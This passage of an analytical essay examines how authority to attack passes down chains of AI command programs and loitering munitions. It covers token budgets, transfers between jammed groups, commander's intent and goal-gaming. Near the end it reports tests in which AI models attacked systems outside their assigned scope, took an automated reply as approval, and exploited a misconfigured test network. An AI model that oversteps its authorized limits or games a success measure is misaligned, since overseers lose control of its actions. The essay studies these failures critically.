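Prakash tested a related protocol, built on Biscuit, against six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token failed to stop two of the six: delegating beyond the permitted depth and delegating without giving a reason. Prakash's protocol allows a depth of three by default and rejects any transfer with an empty reason, although it cannot check that the reason is true.

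None of the six attacks involved several agents spending the same budget. Prakash explains that a token's budget is a limit for that token, not a running balance, and leaves tracking the total to the surrounding software.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a third system, which uses authorization tokens called macaroons. It reports that an agent can narrow a macaroon locally 30 times faster than it can get a narrower token from a central server. Because the narrowing is local, a jammed command program could still do it, but in this design the munitions receiving the final token would have to check it with the central server.

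AgentCap also reacts to suspicious behaviour. Each program starts with a trust score of 0.8, which falls by 30 per cent after every refused or abnormal action. Three in a row reduce the score to 0.27, and a program loses all its authority below 0.3. This could stop a malfunctioning command program quickly, but an enemy could also trigger it just by feeding the program false reports that led it to make three forbidden requests.

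### One limit in three copies

AgentCap's budget condition compares each child with its parent, but not with the parent's other children. Suppose the command program has a limit of eight attacks and gives each of the three groups a token for "at most eight attacks". All three tokens are valid because none exceeds the parent's limit, but together they authorize 24 attacks.

The hypothetical munitions destroy themselves when they attack, so twelve of them could make only twelve attacks. If they were reusable drones with several bombs each, they could make all 24 attacks, with a forecast 48 deaths. Each group would have obeyed its order, and an investigator examining the tokens one at a time would find nothing wrong.

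Groups that have lost contact cannot keep a shared count, as explained earlier. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain why narrowing a token does not solve this. An agent can give the same narrow permission to two others without widening it, but both may then spend the same last dollar.

This already happens in commercial software. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets. It proposes using a programming language that prevents budgets from being copied. A parent agent can give part of its budget to another agent, but it then no longer has that part. The protection works only inside one program, and any code with permission to create budgets can still create a new one. The three groups of munitions run on separate computers, so a programming language cannot enforce the limit across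 them.

Dividing the eight attacks before launch, the remedy suggested earlier, would give the groups three, three and two. But a group that finds no radars keeps attacks it cannot use, while another may find more radars than it is allowed to attack.

Suppose the box contains eight radars, each equally likely to be in any group's area, and no group can leave its own area. With the 3, 3 and 2 split, the munitions attack 6.4 radars on average. If the groups could always share unused attacks, the average would rise to 7.7, still short of eight because each group has only four munitions. The fixed split therefore leaves about 1.3 more radars unattacked on average, which could matter a great deal to the pilots who have to fly past them.

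### Lending an attack to another group

The *escrow* method, which Patrick O'Neil described for databases in 1986, keeps the safety of a fixed split and recovers some of the lost attacks. Suppose a shop has eight items in stock and one customer has claimed three but not yet paid. The database sets those three aside and lets other customers claim only the remaining five. If the payment fails, the three items go back into stock. Other sales can proceed while the payment is pending, and the shop never sells more items than it has.

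*Bounded counters* apply the idea to several copies of a database that sometimes lose contact with one another. Each copy holds a number of rights, and using one lowers the count by one. A copy can use its own rights without contacting the others. When it runs out, it must get more from another copy, which requires a link to that copy but not to the rest.

In the invented mission, the northern group might find nothing while the southern group uses its three attacks and then finds a fourth radar. The northern group subtracts one attack from its own allowance and sends it south in a signed message. It must subtract the attack before sending the message, because if it waited for a reply, both groups could use the attack while the reply was on its way. If jamming blocks the message, neither group can use that attack until contact returns, but the total stays within eight. Each transfer also needs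 its own number so that the southern group does not count a repeated message twice.

| Method | Most attacks by the twelve munitions | When it needs a link |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the full limit for each group | 12 | never |
| Fixed split of 3, 3 and 2 | 8 | never |
| One shared count | 8 | before every attack |
| Split with transfers | 8 | only to move an attack between groups |

No protocol can entirely remove the need for a communication link. If one of eight authorized attacks remains and two groups have lost contact, neither can find out whether the other has used it. Letting both attack risks a ninth attack, so at most one group can have permission, and someone must have decided which one before the link failed. Zhu and Wang make this argument for AI agents in general.

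They also describe a repair that breaks the limit. If a controller loses contact with an agent, it may treat the agent as failed and return its unused budget to the others. In the invented mission, suppose a munition in the western group reports that it is about to attack and then loses its link. After five minutes, the command program gives that attack to the southern group, which uses it. But the western munition still works and dives as planned. If the other seven attacks have also taken place, the order has produced nine attacks.

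Waiting longer does not solve this, because a munition that has attacked, one that has crashed and one whose link is jammed are all silent. A lease helps only in part, because it prevents the munition from attacking after it lapses but does not show whether the munition attacked before then. Zhu and Wang would keep the attack recorded as outstanding until a signed report confirmed it, or until the receiving system proved that it had not happened and could no longer happen. Without either, the attack stays unavailable for the rest of the night. A munition that lands with its warhead intact could provide the proof, but probably too late to be useful.

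Zhu and Wang checked their design with two programs that explore possible sequences of events in small cases, and by crashing two database processes at awkward moments. No sequence they examined exceeded the issued budget. The guarantee depends on trustworthy storage at each branch, so it does not cover an enemy who alters a captured munition's memory. They did not test live AI models or a deployed system.

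Their budgets can have several parts, so the order could divide up more than the number of attacks. For example, it could allow each group three attacks and two forecast deaths, without letting the group exchange one for the other. Munitions could then keep to a cap on forecast deaths for the whole night without being in contact, though some of that allowance would also go unused.

### Two valid permissions and one unapproved attack

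A machine can also stay within every token it holds and still do something nobody approved. Suppose the commander lets a group attack radars, subject to the 500 m gate around protected sites. A medical liaison officer separately lets the same group update the list of those sites, to correct outdated entries overnight. The group's software finds a radar 400 m from a listed hospital. It removes the hospital from the list, perhaps because a blurred image shows an empty building, and then attacks without asking the duty officer. Both tokens are valid, but the commander never agreed to let the attacker decide which sites were protected.

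AgentCap can forbid a session from holding two such permissions together, but someone has to think of the combination first. In tests, it blocked both of the forbidden combinations tried. Suresh and Gao provide a program that checks every pair of permissions against the policy and reports which pairs an agent may hold together. Their banking policy forbids nine of the 55 possible pairs among eleven permissions. In another policy, the program found an operation that no agent could perform because the rules both required and forbade the same combination.

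Checking permissions in pairs is not enough if harm requires three together. AgentCap turns a ban on three permissions into separate bans on each pair, which would also block harmless and perhaps necessary combinations. A ban within one session also does not stop a program in another session from editing the list for the first program.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes judging each action by what the agent has already done. An agent that had read confidential files could not send messages outside the company later in the same session, even though it could normally do so. By the same logic, a group that had edited the list of protected sites could not attack near any site it had changed. This rule is better for the hospital example because it leaves both permissions usable elsewhere. Tallam measured a version of the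 decision software but has not tested the full design against attacks on live agents.

Tallam also limits an agent to the authority that every member of its chain shares. This addresses the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with little authority gets a more powerful one to act for it. A reconnaissance drone with no permission to attack could not order a strike through a group controller, because the two do not share that permission. But the drone could still report a nonexistent radar. The controller would then attack on its own authority, and the chain of tokens would look normal.

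The command program itself could split a harmful plan among several drones. It might have one drone jam the local phone network and another attack a radar beside a village, so that survivors could not call an ambulance. Neither drone would have information about the other's task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that it is hard for agents to detect malicious intent in isolated subtasks, because the harm may become visible only when someone combines the results. The check therefore has to cover the command program's whole plan before the program divides it into tasks.

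### Who answers for the last link

If a munition kills people near the hospital, a signed chain can show which group controller authorized it and which program authorized the controller, but nobody can punish those machines. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger an "accountability vacuum", because the person at the top of a long chain cannot reasonably inspect every link. They also warn against putting a person in the chain to absorb the blame without real control over the result. The duty officer, with 25 seconds for each case, would be in much the same position.

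One proposed remedy is a "liability firebreak". At set points in the chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a human for new authority. The first option makes sense in commerce, where a company is responsible for each agent and can pay compensation. A group controller cannot pay compensation, so a named officer would have to accept responsibility for its choices before launch. The second option is an escalation gate, and the group would have to stop attacking if jamming prevented it from reaching a human.

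An AI command program passes on any instruction that satisfies its checks, whereas a soldier can question a strange order, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial for obeying it. This difference weakens one possible defense of such programs, which is that generals already answer for soldiers they did not choose. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests, but they do not show that current models would do so reliably.

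It seems fair to hold a commander responsible for choosing to let machines redelegate authority, provided the commander had accurate test results for the software. If those results were false or missing, more responsibility belongs to whoever supplied or approved the system. The redelegation depth in the order would be a useful record of the commander's choice. With a depth of zero, the commander or a human subordinate must name each munition and its share of the attacks. Eisenhower took a similar position when he objected to his commanders passing on their nuclear authority without his specific approval.

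### Software that directs swarms

The Pentagon is working on both parts of such a system. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes the Agent Network project, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In the same month, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize contest for an "orchestrator", software that directs groups of uncrewed vehicles. A commander would state the intended effect, limits and timing in plain language, and the software would turn this into instructions for the vehicles.

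In the orchestrator, a person sets the goal and software is supposed to divide the tasks. It is less clear who would divide them in Agent Network, whose stated purpose covers both advice to human planners and more direct control. Neither project appears to have published rules for sharing out a limit such as eight attacks, or for deciding how far down machines may pass authority. The Pentagon assured Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that could still mean that a person approves every mission while software decides which drone attacks which target.

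Plain-language orders add another step at which authority can change. Veski and colleagues built software that turns a user's sentence into a list of permissions before any agent starts work. It retrieved the right set in about 90 per cent of their test cases. That accuracy may be acceptable for office software, where a missing permission causes a delay and an extra one often goes unused. If an orchestrator turned "clear the route before dawn" into the wrong area or expiry time, the munitions would operate within those incorrect limits.

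The commander could catch such an error by reading the resulting limits before signing them. Nobody could review every later transfer between groups, since transfers might happen several times a minute. The order could instead set fixed rules for them. It could cap each group at four attacks, forbid any transfer to a machine outside the original twelve, and require a human decision before the command program changed a group's area.

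## Orders obeyed to the letter and against their purpose

Fixed rules like these can keep a command program within its limits but cannot make it do anything useful. The munitions in the invented mission could use all eight attacks on obsolete radars and decoys, and every check would pass, because no condition in the token refers to the aircraft that need to cross the box. They could also destroy a radar whose signals headquarters was using for intelligence.

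Suppose the box contains ten radars, and three of them can reach the aircraft's route. The munitions attack eight of the ten without regard to the route, and every attack succeeds. The chance that they destroy all three dangerous radars is

(8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 0.47

or 47 per cent. If the enemy adds ten convincing decoys, the munitions hit eight of 20 and the chance falls to 5 per cent. A real attack could go worse than this random choice. A careful crew may switch on a modern radar only briefly, while a decoy can transmit all night, so the munitions would tend to find the decoys first.

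The intelligence source is hard to protect. The commander could add that radar to the list of sites that need human approval, but an enemy who recovered a crashed munition might read the list, find one of its own radars there and guess why. Headquarters may also have kept the source secret from the commander, in which case the people who wrote the order would not have known to exclude the radar.

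### What officers tell subordinates

Armies try to close the gap between an order's wording and its purpose by telling human subordinates what the operation is for. This explanation, called the *commander's intent*, is meant to guide them when their detailed orders no longer fit. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". It is central to *mission command*, an approach with roots in the Prussian army, in which the commander sets the aim and the limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Under Australian doctrine, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative in pursuit of the aim.

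The intent for the invented mission might read: "Our aircraft must be able to cross the box tonight. Destroy the radars that can reach their route." A lieutenant given this intent would not use an attack on an obsolete radar in a far corner. If the pilots changed their route, they would look for different radars without waiting for a new list.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, an earlier chapter with the same main title, notes that officers must obey orders but may interpret them and depart from a plan when necessary. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. One battle cannot prove that looser orders work better, and Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found Western armies differ considerably in how they practise mission command.

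Discretion also fails when the information is wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorized his men to fire. Although Ramos knew exactly what his mission was for, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

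He concludes that AI could usefully flag contradictions in such reports but should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because it computes and does not judge. His own case supports using AI to flag contradictions more than it supports keeping AI out of lethal decisions, since the mistaken judgment was human. But he also recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. Armies can give officers discretion partly because officers, unlike munitions, have to answer for the result if they misuse it.

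### Latitude to do less and latitude to do more

Software that pursued the commander's purpose could decline a permitted attack or carry out a forbidden one on the basis of that purpose. A designer can let it decline permitted attacks without letting it carry out forbidden ones by having it treat the purpose only as a reason not to attack.

| Situation | Under the token | A subordinate who knows the purpose | Software whose purpose can only rule attacks out |
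|---|---|---|---|
| An obsolete radar far from the route | may attack | saves the attack | does not attack |
| A radar that headquarters uses for intelligence | may attack | leaves it alone, if told | may attack, unless the order excludes it |
| A modern radar 200 m outside the box that can reach the route | may not attack | asks, and might attack if nobody answers | may not attack |
| A modern radar beside the route with an estimated toll of three | may not attack | asks for a new order | may not attack |
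| The pilots cancel at 03:00 and the message does not get through | may attack | continues | may attack |

This arrangement resembles attenuation, because the purpose becomes one more condition that can only narrow the order. The third and fourth rows show the harm this can do. A dangerous radar survives, and a pilot may die because the software kept to a line that a sensible officer would have crossed. But software that could cross the line by 200 m for the sake of the aircraft could use the same reasoning to cross it by 20 km. The last row shows that understanding the purpose does not make up for missing news.

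Hepworth and colleagues would give machines more latitude. In their fictional example, a commander orders a robot vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery by a concealed route. If a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and only reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends the commander a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

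Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should. Their case is good for an evacuation, because waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier, and the vehicle could still have turned back if the commander had objected. The same rule would be dangerous at the invented mission's gate. A munition that found a radar 400 m from a hospital and could not reach the duty officer would attack, and nobody can approve or reverse a dive halfway through.

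The example is also weak evidence that machines can use a commander's intent, because its authors chose everything the vehicle did. They use it to revise an earlier assessment of whether machines could apply intent, orders and initiative, changing the answer from "yes and no" to yes for intent and orders and a qualified yes for initiative. But they acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of a mission.

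Before leaving, the vehicle in their example repeats the mission back to the commander, with its chosen route and main constraints. This step would be useful in any case. A command program could likewise list the radars it would attack first and those it would ignore, and if an obsolete radar came first, the commander could correct the program before launch.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) takes the stricter view that humans must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values, including a decision not to act. A machine may only carry out what people have already decided. A guided torpedo does this, but an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat might not. The difference depends on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders, and the paper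 concedes that there is no clear boundary between the two cases.

By this standard, a munition that weighed a radar's importance to the aircraft against two civilian deaths would be making a moral decision, even if it then did not attack. Planners could avoid this by ranking the radars themselves. The munition would follow the ranking without interpreting the purpose of its orders, but the ranking would be wrong if the pilots changed their route.

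### Missions written as goals

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have tried to include goals as well as limits in orders for machines. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a "mission execution ontology" developed with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, which funded the project. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, so that a program can draw conclusions and find contradictions. This one covers missions, goals, intended outcomes, constraints, end conditions, vehicles and the features a vehicle needs for a task.

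Each goal can end in success, failure or an "exception", such as a breach of an ethical constraint. The order states what the vehicle does next in each case. If a launch succeeds, the vehicle moves on to its search, and if the launch fails, it starts troubleshooting. After an exception, it might wait for instructions.

This simple structure makes orders easier to check. A mission with eight phases, each with three possible outcomes, has 24 phase outcomes in all. If no phase repeats, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, which a computer can try one by one. The school's researchers learned the value of this from two underwater vehicles. The first, Phoenix, used a more human-like form of reasoning, and they found they could not in general prove its missions correct. They checked every possible outcome for its successor, Aries.

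Under the newer method, staff write a mission in a structured, human-readable language. Software converts it into statements in the ontology and searches them for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Staff then try the mission in a simulator. Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four naval missions: recovering a sailor who fell overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship against pirates, and responding to warship signals that seem to come from a hospital ship.

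In the hospital ship mission, an enemy creates false signals to provoke an attack. In one version, the robots attack the ship as soon as they detect a threat, which Brutzman and colleagues call a war crime. In the other, the robots compare the signals with other evidence and need a person's permission to use lethal force. They hold their fire, report the threat and search for whoever is responsible.

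The comparison explains the design but does not test it, because the researchers drew both decision diagrams and chose the rules that determine each outcome. The project also produced simulator visualizations of all four missions, but Brutzman and colleagues write that the full method still needs to be demonstrated for each one. Better identification and a human approval step save the hospital ship without the machine having to understand the purpose of its orders.

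A condition for success would be the more useful addition to the invented mission. The token specifies when the munitions must stop, but not when they have done enough. If the order included the goal "no radar that can reach the route still works", the munitions could stop after destroying the three dangerous radars and leave up to five attacks unused. The software could also reject an order that required munitions to search until 06:00 when they had fuel only until 05:30.

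It could not show the staff that they had chosen the wrong goal. Brutzman and colleagues want commanders to be confident that a machine will do what they order and will not do what they forbid. A machine can meet both requirements and still destroy the wrong eight radars, if those are the ones it was ordered to destroy.

### Directives written in advance

Devitt proposes a broader document, the *advance control directive*, for machines that will operate where people cannot intervene. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would work through the mission in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold their attention.

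The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks, assign responsibility for each function, and specify what records the machine must keep. Reviewers could then compare the result with the commander's goals as well as with the limits set on the machine.

The idea comes from advance care directives in medicine, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments they would not want if they later became unable to decide. Devitt accepts that, although the directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, much evidence indicates that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change quickly, and it is hard to discuss enough of the possibilities beforehand.

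Mission planners face the same difficulty. If ten yes-or-no facts could affect whether an attack makes sense, they can combine in 1,024 ways, too many for a staff to discuss before 02:00. When a medical directive does not fit the situation, a doctor or relative can still ask what the patient would have wanted, but Devitt points out that an autonomous system will not be able to change its mind or deviate from the actions people authorized. Devitt sees some advantage in this, because planners may be able to cover a limited set of functions well. But the commander's stated values can guide only the people who write and review the directive, because the machine follows only the instructions they derived from those values.

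Some of those instructions could be simple. The directive might reserve three of the eight attacks for the dangerous radars near the route, leaving at most five for other radars, however many the munitions found first. In the earlier example, the chance of destroying all three dangerous radars would rise from 47 per cent to 100, provided the munitions found them and every attack succeeded. Ten decoys would make no difference unless the software misidentified one as a dangerous radar. Groups without contact would each need their own reserve, so planners would have to assign the reserved attacks to the munitions searching near the route.

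This rule still depends on what the planners knew. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that deciding in advance gives people more time to deliberate but less accurate information about the situation. They therefore recommend making moral decisions early where possible and adjusting them later, but a munition whose communications are jammed cannot receive those adjustments.

Devitt also borrows the medical requirement of informed consent. A patient who received misleading information about a treatment has not validly agreed to it. Devitt argues that a commander is likewise not fully responsible for the directive if others provided only partial information to serve their own agenda. A legitimate need for secrecy creates a similar problem. If intelligence officers did not tell the commander that they were using one of the radars, they bear much of the responsibility for its loss.

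Devitt proposes a method, not a tested system. Applying it would take a lot of staff time, though an army could reuse much of the text for later missions with the same weapon.

### Meeting the measure and missing the point

Adding a condition for success creates a new way to fail, because software can satisfy what its sensors measure and stay within every limit without achieving what the commander wants. Suppose the munitions are allowed to stop once they detect no radar pulses for ten minutes. The enemy could switch off its radars for ten minutes and switch them back on when the aircraft arrived. An AI command program that planners had trained to reach the condition quickly might move the munitions behind a hill, where they would detect no pulses.

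Hepworth and colleagues imagine a harmless case in which a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because the score its designers used to train it gave too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers might think instead that the vehicle had grown attached to him.

The more dramatic 2023 story of a US Air Force drone that attacked its own operator was only a thought experiment, but a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, offers a mild real example. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI gave two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the single objective of obtaining a particular administrator's credential in a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run, but a mistake in the network's configuration had let the model reach protected systems without first breaking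 into the machines in front of them. No instruction forbade this, but it made the test easier than its designers intended, and the measured result, whether the model obtained the credential, did not reveal the problem.

### Leaving the authorized scope

A system that exceeds its authorized scope breaks the limits of its orders, which is a different failure from staying within those limits while defeating the orders' purpose. In September 2026, AISI published simulated tests of whether models would exceed their scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a cyberattack on software outside the scope of its assigned security test in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards designed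 to block such activity.

Unclear wording cannot explain all of this. AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but even then GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets on the internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model justified its actions as not dangerous or not forbidden. A well-designed token makes the second justification irrelevant, because the check refuses any action the order does not permit, even if no rule forbids it.

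GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

That reply is close to what a commander tells a trusted subordinate under mission command. A trained officer would normally take it as freedom to choose a method within existing orders, but the model sometimes took it as permission to disregard them. A command program might make the same mistake if the duty officer's station in the invented mission sent automatic acknowledgements. Requiring the signed approval for a single target, described earlier, would keep the munitions from acting on that mistake.

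Real incidents suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations. Help Net Security reports that AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation in July and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security evaluations. In that case, people had also misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet.

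### From software agents to weapons

AISI measured the 29.2 per cent rate by testing a model with its safeguards off, on a task that involved attacking computer systems, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a weapon would leave its box. The institute also warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

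A loitering munition has far fewer options than a software agent. It can fly, search, wait and dive, but it cannot invent an identity or persuade a reviewer to approve something. If it attacks outside the box, the cause is probably a navigation error or a software fault, not a plan. The AISI results are more relevant to the AI command program, which can write messages, divide tasks and perhaps edit lists.

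The military case is worse in some ways. An armed force might have to remove some of a commercial model's safeguards, since they could block the planning of attacks. Jamming could prevent anyone from monitoring or stopping the program. Nobody can undo a strike, whereas an administrator can often restore a damaged computer from a backup.

The credential test is relevant because a check outside the model protects the limits only if the model cannot tamper with it. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to compromise the hardened network and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, both much longer than the four-hour mission. But a command program might be connected to military computers for weeks before launch. The test did make the models' task easier, though, because no human defenders responded and AISI had turned off some protections. Even so, a checking computer that accepts only short messages in a fixed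 format would be safer than one on the same network as the command program.

Armies could measure the two failures separately in trials. Officers who knew the purpose of a simulated mission would mark each attack the program proposed that was permitted but pointless, and testers would count its attempts to exceed the limits. Suppose one version clears the route in 60 of 100 trials and never tries to leave the box, while another clears it in 90 but tries to leave the box in five. A single success score would favour the second version, but the commander would have good reason to choose the first. An outside check should block those five attempts, but it could not enforce conditions that depend on the program's own reports, such as the civilian estimate.
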